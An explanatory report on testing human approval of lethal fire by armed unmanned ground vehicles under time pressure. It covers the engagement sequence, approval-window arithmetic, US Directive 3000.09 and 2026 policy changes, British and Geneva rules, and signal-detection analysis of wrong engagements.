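# Testing Human Approval of Lethal Fire by Armed Ground Robots Under Time Pressure

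## Where the human decision sits in a robot's engagement sequence

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with nobody aboard, controlled by a remote driver, software or both. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, deal with homemade bombs and scout ahead of troops, and some UGVs carry guns. The gun usually sits on a remote weapon station, a motorised mount with cameras and a fire-control computer that lets the gunner sit elsewhere. *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014) describes the standard American model, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), which has a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. The US Army had by then fitted it to more than twenty kinds of platform, from the Humvee to the Abrams tank.

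The gunner of a crewed vehicle can sit under armour a metre or two below the gun, while a UGV's gunner works remotely over a radio link or a cable. Software can now do much of the gunner's old work: finding objects, sorting them by type, tracking them and keeping the gun aimed at them. The main task armies have kept for a person is giving permission to fire. There is little evidence on how well this works, partly because there are few such weapons to study. Armies have adopted armed UGVs more slowly than armed drones, according to Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand*, with Ukraine's wartime engineers the main exception.

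### One engagement, from search to damage assessment

Two documents give enough detail to follow a single engagement from start to finish. *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) describes Wingman, a US Army programme that put a machine gun on an unmanned Humvee. *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), a patent from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace, sets out a design but contains no test results.

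In a hypothetical case, a UGV covers a lane at the edge of a village, and a man carrying something long crosses the gap between two walls.

**Search.** Before the search, people load the rules for the area, which cover what the software should report and when it may fire. An operator (the person who controls the robot or its weapon) also switches the robot into autonomous mode. The software then sweeps the cameras across a sector. The operator may be doing something else during this time. In Wingman, a crew of five in one vehicle ran that vehicle and a single robot, and two of the five were the robot's driver and gunner.

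During detection, the software reports an object once its confidence score passes a level that someone set in advance. That level determines which objects the operator sees. A low level fills the screen with harmless objects such as bushes and goats, but a high one leaves out real attackers, so the operator cannot approve or refuse fire on them.

During classification, the software matches a shape to a label such as "person" or "truck". The label doesn't include the context needed to tell whether a person is a fighter with a rifle or a farmer with a spade.

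During **nomination**, the software locks onto the man and proposes him as a target. In the Kongsberg patent, the request may include still images, the target's position, a threat class and a map of friendly forces' positions. Engineers use the term "aided target recognition" for software that does these first steps for a human.

**Inspection and approval.** The operator looks at the material, compares it with whatever else is known about the lane, and approves, refuses or does nothing. Approval authorises firing at this particular target. In the Kongsberg design, the operator also chooses between gun and missile.

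**Aiming.** The computer calculates range, elevation and lead, and the motors swing the gun. Software has become good at keeping a gun aimed at a moving object. Barth (2026) reports an Army project, tested in April 2026, in which a CROWS engaged drones while its own vehicle was moving, though a drone against the sky is easier to pick out than a man between walls.

Before sending the trigger signal, the Kongsberg software checks whether the lock on the target held with high confidence during the wait, whether the approval arrived within an acceptable time, and whether the system stayed stable. It notifies the operator and then fires. Under a similar rule, Wingman's weapon had to hold fire despite the approval if the software lost track of the target or the gun would have fired towards non-hostiles. If conditions later allowed firing, the operator had to approve again.

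**Damage assessment.** The robot sends back information on the result, and the operator judges whether the threat is over. Designers must decide whether a second burst needs a second approval, which is important because the person fired on may by then be wounded or have dropped what they were carrying.

Schaefer and colleagues are not quite consistent about who pulls the trigger. In one passage the weapon engages authorised targets autonomously, but in another the system keeps the gun pointed while the user adjusts the aim and pulls the trigger. This difference matters a great deal for testing, because a gunner can still hold back at the last moment, whereas once an operator has sent an approval, the machine controls that moment.

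### Remote control, in the loop and on the loop

Under remote control, or teleoperation, a human makes all the decisions and the machine carries them out at a distance. With a human in the loop, software may do everything up to the shot, but nothing fires without approval. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself within limits that people set beforehand, unless a supervisor stops it. Out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. (Military policy draws its legal categories along somewhat different lines.)

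Kongsberg defines five levels of autonomy. The first is plain teleoperation, and the second adds assistance to the operator. At the third, the robot searches for and acquires targets, then hands over to a human for inspection or engagement. At the fourth, the robot also fires, once an operator has authorised the engagement. The fifth is pre-authorised engagement, for example of one class of object inside a defined area, with a human supervising. The company labels the first four "man-in-the-loop", so the term covers both a gunner aiming with a joystick and an operator approving an engagement from a still image.

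The easiest way to tell whether a human is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing, whether because they are distracted, unsure, injured or out of radio contact. With a human in the loop, the robot holds its fire, and any soldiers it was protecting may be harmed. A robot with a human on the loop fires unless the operator stops it, so it may shoot someone the software wrongly identified as a target.

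In 2014 Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at Picatinny Arsenal, told Lopez that his team could easily make existing weapon stations aim and fire autonomously. The team kept them teleoperated because of military doctrine and because the sensors and processors of the day gave little or no assurance of what the gun had engaged. Twelve years later, the work has moved towards the fourth level. The Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount that the US Marine Corps has chosen for a counter-drone system, detects, identifies and tracks targets before presenting them for approval. Its maker says it cannot engage people without human oversight. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* argues that this reduces oversight to one decision, possibly made under pressure and based largely on the software's own output.

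### The approval window

How much pressure depends on arithmetic. The approval window is the time left for the human decision after subtracting the machine's share from the time during which the target can be engaged:

approval window = engagement time − (sensing + transmission + aiming)

Suppose the man in the lane takes 8 seconds to cross the gap. The software takes 1.5 seconds to detect him, classify him and settle the track. Sending the request and the reply by radio takes half a second in total, and the gun takes 1 second to swing and steady. These steps take 3 seconds, which leaves 5 for the operator. The figures are invented, but with any weapon of this kind, the operator has only the time that the machine's steps leave over.

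In five seconds, the operator has to notice the alert, find the man in the picture, check the map for a friendly patrol, decide, and press a button. An operator who was looking at another screen when the alert came may have only three seconds to look.

A second target leaves the operator less time to decide. If another man steps into the gap and his nomination arrives 2 seconds after the first, his own 5-second window starts at once. An operator who spends the full 5 seconds on the first man then has 2 seconds left for the second. If both nominations arrive together, the operator must make two decisions in 5 seconds, which allows 2.5 seconds each, or less if the gun cannot swing towards one man while the operator studies the other.

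With a closing threat, the time available ends when the target gets too near. Suppose the sensors detect a car 200 metres from a checkpoint, and the soldiers there need it stopped before it is 80 metres away. At 15 metres per second, the car covers those 120 metres in 8 seconds. The machine takes 3 of them, so the operator again has 5. At 20 metres per second, the car takes 6 seconds, and the operator has 3. A one-third increase in speed cuts the operator's time by 40 per cent because the machine still takes 3 seconds. Extra radio delay also reduces the operator's time.

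Faster machines could give the operator more time to decide. If the machine's share fell from 3 seconds to 0.3, the operator watching the lane would have 7.7 seconds instead of 5. But a commander can instead use the faster machine to shoot sooner, and armies tend to advertise speed. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* reports a claim of greater speed from the manufacturer ARX Robotics, about a trial in Kenya where two UGVs served as forward scouts for a digital targeting network. The claim covers the whole cycle from sensing to effect and does not show how long any person had to judge a target.

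Besides time, an operator needs authority, competence and awareness of the situation, according to Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an article about ships. An operator who has plenty of time but doesn't know what is behind a wall still has to guess when deciding whether to fire.

### What is different on the ground

Most public argument about remote killing concerns aircraft, but a UGV has a worse view than an aircraft. Its camera may sit only a metre or two above the ground, so long grass, a parked car or a low wall can hide half of one person and all of anyone behind them. Targets are visible briefly and only in part, so the 8 seconds in the example are not especially harsh. New Atlas calls the land battlefield arguably the most cluttered and chaotic setting for autonomous machines, and gives this as one reason UGVs lag behind robots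 at sea and in the air.

The weapons also differ. The drones in Testa's comparison in Lopez launch a single guided missile, while his team's guns fire ten unguided bullets a second. A two-second burst is twenty rounds, and nobody can call them back. Civilians and friendly soldiers may be in the same lane of fire, at the target's range or just beyond it, and a map of friendly positions helps only as far as it is current.

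People on the ground may also try to surrender. In inSüdthüringen's *Panzer ohne Personal*, Marius Pletsch of the German Peace Society warns that a robot tank could fail to recognise that a soldier is surrendering and shoot him. The arms executive Armin Papperger says in the same article that a human should always decide whether to fire. This addresses Pletsch's concern only if the human can see the surrender. A soldier who stops, puts something down and raises his hands may well do so after the operator has approved the shot.

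The radio link limits what the operator can see before approving fire. Hills and buildings block signals, and an enemy can jam them. Live video needs a high-bandwidth link, which Kongsberg notes has a shorter range than a low-bandwidth one. Kongsberg's solution is two radios, one for video and manual control and a more dependable low-bandwidth one for approvals. The robot can then work beyond the range of live video, but the operator may be judging from stills, which show a raised hand only if they were taken at the right instant. A similar setup was used at Fort Knox in October 2026, where four UGVs searched for simulated targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles could not fire without human approval, and OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that each detection reached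 the operator as a cropped image.

The rule at Picatinny was that when the link drops altogether, the weapon stops what it is doing and starts nothing new. This protects bystanders but not the soldier who is relying on the gun, and Testa acknowledged that troops under attack need a weapon that doesn't keep stopping because of lost messages.

### Why testing the parts does not test the sequence

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, such as whether the software detects vehicles as often as the contract requires, or whether the gun stops within the required time after the link fails. Validation means checking whether the system does what its users need in realistic conditions. For an armed UGV, that means checking whether a tired crew, with a poor picture and civilians nearby, shoots the people it meant to shoot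 and nobody else. A robot can pass every verification test and still fail validation if the specification left something out.

In the lane example, the recogniser correctly detects an armed man and the operator correctly approves fire. Before the gun fires, the man ducks behind the wall, a villager steps out from the same spot, and the tracking software transfers the lock to the villager. The gun hits where it is pointed and kills the villager. This is an outdated approval, one that was right when the operator gave it but no longer matches the scene when the weapon fires. The recogniser, operator and gun would all score well if tested separately. The failure comes from how the parts interact, so only a test that runs them together, with real delays and people who move, can find it.

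The parts also affect each other. An operator may do well on clear photographs in a laboratory, but in the field the recogniser selects the pictures the operator sees, and any smoke or shadow that misled the recogniser is in those pictures too.

Wingman shows on a small scale what integrating these systems involves. Its driving software came from an Army vehicle centre, its targeting software from a Navy laboratory and its screens from a contractor. In January 2017 Schaefer and colleagues spent three days linking them in simulation. They had to build matching virtual terrain in two simulators and get the driving and targeting software to share the vehicle's location. By the end the systems worked together, but nobody had yet measured a human decision. For live firing, the Army's training circular had no guidelines for a team of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, so evaluators used those for a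 remote weapon station on a crewed vehicle. Those guidelines cover putting fire on targets and don't address whether the crew would refuse to fire on a bad one.

Evidence about an approval step therefore has to answer three questions, and a good result on one says little about the others.

*Is the approval correct?* An approval is wrong if it permits fire at anything other than a lawful, intended target, and people make this mistake even without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement over autonomous weapons, starting with a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when his Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Tests must also count refusals, because an operator who refuses everything never makes a wrong approval but leaves the checkpoint undefended.

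An operator who approves every target the software nominates has a perfect record as long as the software is right, whether or not the operator is exercising their own judgement. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, therefore shows up only when some nominations are wrong and the testers know which ones.

To carry out the operator's decision, the weapon must fire at the approved target and no other, while the approval still fits the situation. It must hold fire if the operator refuses, answers too late or loses radio contact before finishing the approval.

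## What military rules require an approval step to achieve

The main American rule on weapons that do part of their own targeting is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to a primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the current version took effect in January 2023. Above all, the directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

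That wording requires the design to allow judgement, but it doesn't require evidence that anyone used it. The judgement may belong to a commander rather than to the person at the screen. The glossary defines terms as narrow as "state transition matrix", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment".

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Washington think tank CSIS made this point before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, adding that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. The phrase "human in the loop" is also missing from the 2023 text, but officials still use it in public. In June 2026, one told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing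 what the Pentagon does, or means to do, and designers could meet the directive without keeping a human in the loop.

### From duties to claims that a test could disprove

The most useful rule for an armed UGV in the Department of Defense directive is that a weapon must complete each engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

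In the village lane example, suppose the operator approves fire when the man has three seconds left to cross, but radio interference delays the approval by four seconds. The man is behind the wall when the approval arrives, so the robot must stop or ask again. Kongsberg's checks before the trigger signal and Wingman's rule that a lost track can require a new approval are both ways to meet this duty.

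The directive sets no limit on how old an approval may be. Someone in command has to set one, because without it testers have no basis for failing a robot that fires on an old approval. For example, an approval could lapse after two seconds, or once the target has moved three metres from where the operator saw him.

A harder problem with this duty is that software can stop or prompt the operator only when it detects that something has gone wrong. If the tracker shifts from the man to a villager, the robot may still report a firm lock, inside the right area and within the time limit. Its log would show no error, so testers need an independent record of where everyone was.

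Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) sets out the interface requirements, whose stated purpose is to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

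All three requirements concern the machine. The paragraph does not cover what the operator must be able to see of the target, how recent the picture must be, or how long the operator must have to look at it. An operator could understand every control on the screen but have only one blurred image for deciding whether to fire on a man.

The testing requirements in Section 3 apply whichever purchasing route a weapon takes. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, then run realistic developmental and operational tests, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must perform in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Tests of an approval step should therefore include an enemy who learns what the recogniser reports and floods the operator with decoys, or who carries his rifle so that it looks like a farmer's spade.

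After initial operational testing, any further changes must be tested to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If an update lowers the confidence score at which the software reports an object, for example, the operator may get three times as many nominations in the same hour. The approval button still works as before, but the old results on how well people use it no longer apply.

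The definition of failure also covers human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, as well as malfunctions. Reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, and the definition rules out never engaging anything as a way to do this. Testers therefore have an official reason to count wrong refusals.

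An unintended engagement is defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition does not settle whether a mistaken approval counts. If an operator mistakes a farmer for a fighter and approves fire, the operator intended to shoot that man, but the commander never intended to target farmers. The safest course for a tester is to count wrong approvals separately, whatever the gun then does.

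The table turns the directive's duties into claims, but the claims and methods are one way of applying those duties to an armed UGV.

| Duty in Directive 3000.09 | A claim that a test could disprove | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow human judgement over force (1.2.a) | Operators refuse false nominations and approve correct ones | Plant nominations that testers know to be false, and count both kinds of error |
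| Finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask (1.2.a.(1)(b)) | The gun never fires on an approval that has lapsed | Delay the signal, move the target, and compare each shot with people's true positions |
| Make clear who does what (1.2.a.(3)(a)) | Operators know what the robot will do if they do nothing | Freeze the screen during an engagement and ask them |
| Give feedback on status (1.2.a.(3)(b)) | Operators notice a lost lock before they approve | Break the lock without warning and time the reaction |
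| Give clear procedures for deactivation (1.2.a.(3)(c)) | An operator can stop the gun after approving fire | Call for a stop at random moments between approval and shot |
| Retest after changes (Section 3) | New software does not increase wrong approvals | Run the same scenarios with the old and new versions |

The directive doesn't set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on them. The under secretary also oversees work on concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, the Pentagon's chief AI officer sets policy on how to define requirements and whether they can be tested.

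### Why the approval decides which rules apply

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, and decide when to fire, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Wingman therefore fits this category whether the user or the software fires the weapon.

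A specific target group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class of target. An operator who approves fire on three men lying behind a particular wall has probably selected a group. If the operator instead approves fire on anyone in the lane carrying something long, the robot is selecting its own targets, because the operator has only described a class.

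Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding, but weapons that are only ever semi-autonomous are exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A robot offering both Kongsberg's fourth level, where an operator authorises each engagement, and its fifth, where people authorise a class of target in advance, would not be exempt because one of its modes is autonomous.

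Much depends on whether the operator actually evaluates each target before approving it. If an operator in an exercise receives 200 target nominations, 20 of them deliberately false, and approves them all in under a second each, the software has in practice chosen every target, even though the weapon is formally semi-autonomous.

A Pentagon lawyer could answer that the definition depends on what the weapon's makers and users intend, and that the operator was free to refuse. That is a fair reading, and under it no test result would automatically move a weapon from one category to the other. But the definition also requires the operator to keep control over target selection, and it is hard to see what control this operator kept.

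The mistake would matter because the second review requires senior officials to confirm, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that its capabilities, screens, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons depend most on an operator's approval, but the directive does not require a senior panel to see proof that the operator's judgement works. The armed service concerned must still design these weapons to allow for human judgement, test them, certify operators' training and obtain a legal review.

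Pentagon purchasing rules must require documentation of each decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Results from approval tests would fit well in that document, although the directive doesn't require them.

Another exemption applies directly to ground robots. An autonomous weapon does not need senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects and engages only materiel targets (equipment and supplies, not people) to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations. A UGV could therefore shoot down drones diving at it without senior officials having reviewed the weapon, provided a soldier is watching and can stop it. The parallel exemption for crewed vehicles covers only local defence against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (those that come in large numbers), but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

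Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Because the same gun can fire at a drone or a person, testers would need to check that the drone-defence mode cannot engage people. It is less clear whether a truck with a driver counts as "materiel", since the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary for the definition and doesn't discuss vehicles with people in them.

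Outsiders can check little of the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### What changed in 2026

American policy changed quickly during 2026, though more through plans than through binding rules on approval. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department then had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

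In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to fire at. The manual is unclassified but not public, and what outsiders know of it comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

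For an armed UGV, that would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. But the passage comes from a chapter on the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Elsewhere the manual warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. It also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A machine gun that fires by itself while a supervisor watches could meet that definition,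 even though the corrective action may come after the harm.

The order started an argument about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, and argues for treating the whole chain of software and people behind a strike as a weapon system. The recogniser that determines what an operator sees would then presumably get the same scrutiny as the gun. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours a more modest update. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace, and asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

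The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the January 2023 text is still the one to test against. The Pentagon may have finished a new version and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The White House also wanted standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, by 3 October, but these were to go through internal review first and be published only "where appropriate".

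Meanwhile Hegseth reorganised the offices that buy uncrewed weapons. He created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

The command has no settled role in testing yet. Greenberg Traurig judges in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the portfolio manager's office can already influence testing priorities across the services. The office will also try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Influence over priorities does not include authority to pass or fail a weapon, and the directive leaves oversight of tests with the under secretary for research and engineering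 and the director of operational test and evaluation.

The command is still being planned. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Its milestones cover robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support for the command in Congress.

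Rules for counter-drone weapons give some idea of what faster approval might look like. According to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These rules don't cover ground robots in general, but they matter for a gun mount bought to shoot at drones. If an army later wants to use the mount against people, the use has changed, so the old safety review shouldn't carry over.

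Written duties also depend on people carrying them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small (the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects) and mixes weapons with surveillance and planning tools. But Directive 3000.09 also requires monitoring after fielding, and without it, a change in how operators use an approval button would be easy to miss.

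### British rules, weapons reviews and the Geneva text

Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets the UK Ministry of Defence's rules for AI across all its work. It turns five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, limiting bias and harm, and reliability) into duties that apply throughout a system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

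"Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate levels". But the British approach helps testers more because its principle of responsibility calls for clearly defined means by which people exercise control. If a project team writes down how its operator controls the gun, testers have something to check. Neither country's general rules set a minimum decision time or a maximum rate of wrong approvals.

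Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each state party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party. The United States isn't, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including whether they are consistent with the law of war.

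Article 36 doesn't mention approval or autonomy, and each state decides how to carry out its reviews, but the Protocol's rules on attack do bear on the approval step. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. An operator who has approved fire and then sees the villager step out can cancel the attack only if the robot still accepts an order to stop. A legal reviewer would therefore want to know how long that order takes to work and how often operators judge correctly.

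States have held talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons judged indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument. The group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" from 2024 onwards, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

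On 5 September 2026, the convention's 128 parties agreed by consensus on a non-binding document, so armies have no new legal duty under it to test anything. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility in the parts on human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that negotiators had substantially diluted the text in the last hours.

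In November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The committee wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Whether such a treaty allowed a UGV to fire at people could depend largely on whether the human approval was real, because a UGV that fires at people after a nominal approval comes very close to what the committee wants to ban.

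### "Appropriate judgment" or "meaningful control"

Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than the American one. They haven't agreed on a definition, but the term generally means that a person understands the weapon and the situation, has enough time and information to decide about an attack, and can stop it.

Human Rights Watch and other critics call the American wording vague. The missing glossary entry supports their criticism, since two officials could read "appropriate" differently and both claim to comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic found similar shortcomings in the 2023 directive and its 2012 predecessor. They also note that the 2023 directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone strikes. They ask for transparent reviews, limited use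 of waivers, national legislation and a treaty.

The reply is that people can exercise judgement before a weapon is launched or switched on. In the Department of Defense's first senior review, officials check for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. On this view, a commander who has chosen the area, hours and type of target has already made the important decision, and the meaning of "appropriate" has to be flexible because weapons and settings differ so much.

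When missiles are heading for a ship, having someone confirm each one adds delay but very little knowledge. A planner with an hour, a map and a lawyer may also judge better than an operator with five seconds and a thermal image, so an approval button may not guarantee control.

Planning in advance works much less well for the man in the lane. When the plan is made, nobody knows whether he will be carrying a rifle or a spade, whether he will have raised his hands, or who will be about to step out from behind the wall. Planners can shorten the hours or shrink the area, but if civilians use the lane, a person or a machine still has to tell them apart from fighters at the moment of firing. The directive partly reflects this difference, since its exemptions for supervised autonomous weapons cover materiel targets and not people.

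"Meaningful" is also no easier to measure than "appropriate" until somebody specifies how much time the operator has, what the operator can see, and what error rate is acceptable. But part of the dispute is factual, and tests could help settle it by measuring how many of the mistakes that remain after planning a person catches in a final check of a few seconds.

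## How much a human check can reduce wrong engagements in theory

The number of wrong engagements a final human check prevents depends on how well operators can tell targets from everything else and how readily they approve fire. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately.

Suppose the operator watching the village lane scores each man by how much the object he is carrying looks like a rifle. Fighters score higher than farmers on average, but the scores overlap because a spade half hidden by a wall can score higher than a real rifle. The operator approves fire when the score is above a certain level, called the decision threshold. Approving fire on a fighter is a hit, and refusing is a miss. Approving fire on a farmer is a false alarm, and refusing is a correct rejection.

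Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. An operator who approves fire on 95 per cent of fighters and 20 per cent of farmers has a d′ of 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. The same operator could be stricter and approve fire on only 5 per cent of farmers, but would then approve it on only 80 per cent of fighters. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Reducing both takes a higher d′, which might come from a better picture, more time or more skill.

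### Two detectors in series

The software and the operator of an armed UGV act as two detectors in series, because the operator judges only what the software nominates. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 objects pass in front of the cameras and 100 are targets. The software nominates 90 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of everything else, which gives 90 correct nominations and 90 false ones. If the gun fired on every nomination, half the engagements would be wrong.

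A careful operator approves 95 per cent of the correct nominations and 20 per cent of the false ones. The robot then engages about 86 targets and 18 other objects, so 17 per cent of engagements are wrong. A hurried operator who approves 60 per cent of the false nominations lets through 54 of them, which raises the share of wrong engagements to 39 per cent.

The general rule is easiest to see as a ratio:

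wrong ÷ right engagements = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (software's false-alarm rate ÷ its hit rate) × (operator's false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate)

For the careful operator, the ratio is 9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.2 ÷ 0.95), or 0.21 wrong engagements for each right one. The operator affects only the last term. If 10 of the 1,000 objects were targets instead of 100, the same software and operator would produce about 20 wrong engagements and 9 right ones, so 70 per cent would be wrong. An exercise in which one object in ten is a target therefore understates the share of wrong engagements to expect from a weapon meant for a village where one in a hundred is.

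The army could have achieved some of the improvement from 50 per cent without an operator, by making the software stricter. Suppose nobody checks, and engineers raise the confidence level the software needs to fire until it fires on the same 86 targets as before. On the bell-curve assumption, it would also fire on about 60 other objects, and 41 per cent of engagements would be wrong. The careful operator's 17 per cent is far better than that, but the hurried operator's 39 per cent is only slightly better than what the army could get by changing the setting alone.

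A nomination is evidence, so it ought to influence the operator to some extent. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the best threshold for a person who has both their own view and a yes-or-no signal from a machine. In words, the rule is:

evidence needed = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a wrong engagement ÷ cost of a missed target)

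We can measure the evidence for firing by how many times more likely this picture would be if the man were a target than if he weren't. Suppose a commander considers shooting a farmer ten times worse than letting a fighter go. Among all 1,000 objects, there are nine non-targets for each target, so this ratio must be at least 90 to justify firing. Among nominated objects, targets and non-targets are equally common, so a ratio of 10 is enough. An operator who approves more readily after a nomination may therefore be reasoning correctly, without automation bias.

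Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the best performance a person and a machine can achieve together. If each has a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, together they can reach about 2.06, barely more than the machine alone. The gains are largest when the two are about equally good. But a person who relies too much on a poor aid can do worse than they would alone, and a person who relies too little on a very good one can make the pair do worse than the machine would alone.

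### When the operator and the software make the same mistakes

This assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's. Suppose a tester shows operators pictures of all 900 harmless objects in the example, and they approve fire on 180, or 20 per cent. Applying that rate to the 90 false nominations would be a mistake, because the software doesn't pick them at random.

Suppose 100 of the 900 are look-alikes, such as men carrying spades or pipes, and the other 800 are easy. The software nominates 70 of the look-alikes and 20 of the easy objects, 90 in total, as before. The operator approves fire on 80 per cent of look-alikes and 12.5 per cent of easy objects, which still averages 20 per cent across all 900. But the operator now approves about 58 of the 90 wrong nominations instead of 18. About 41 per cent of engagements are wrong, even though nobody has hurried and both overall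 error rates are unchanged.

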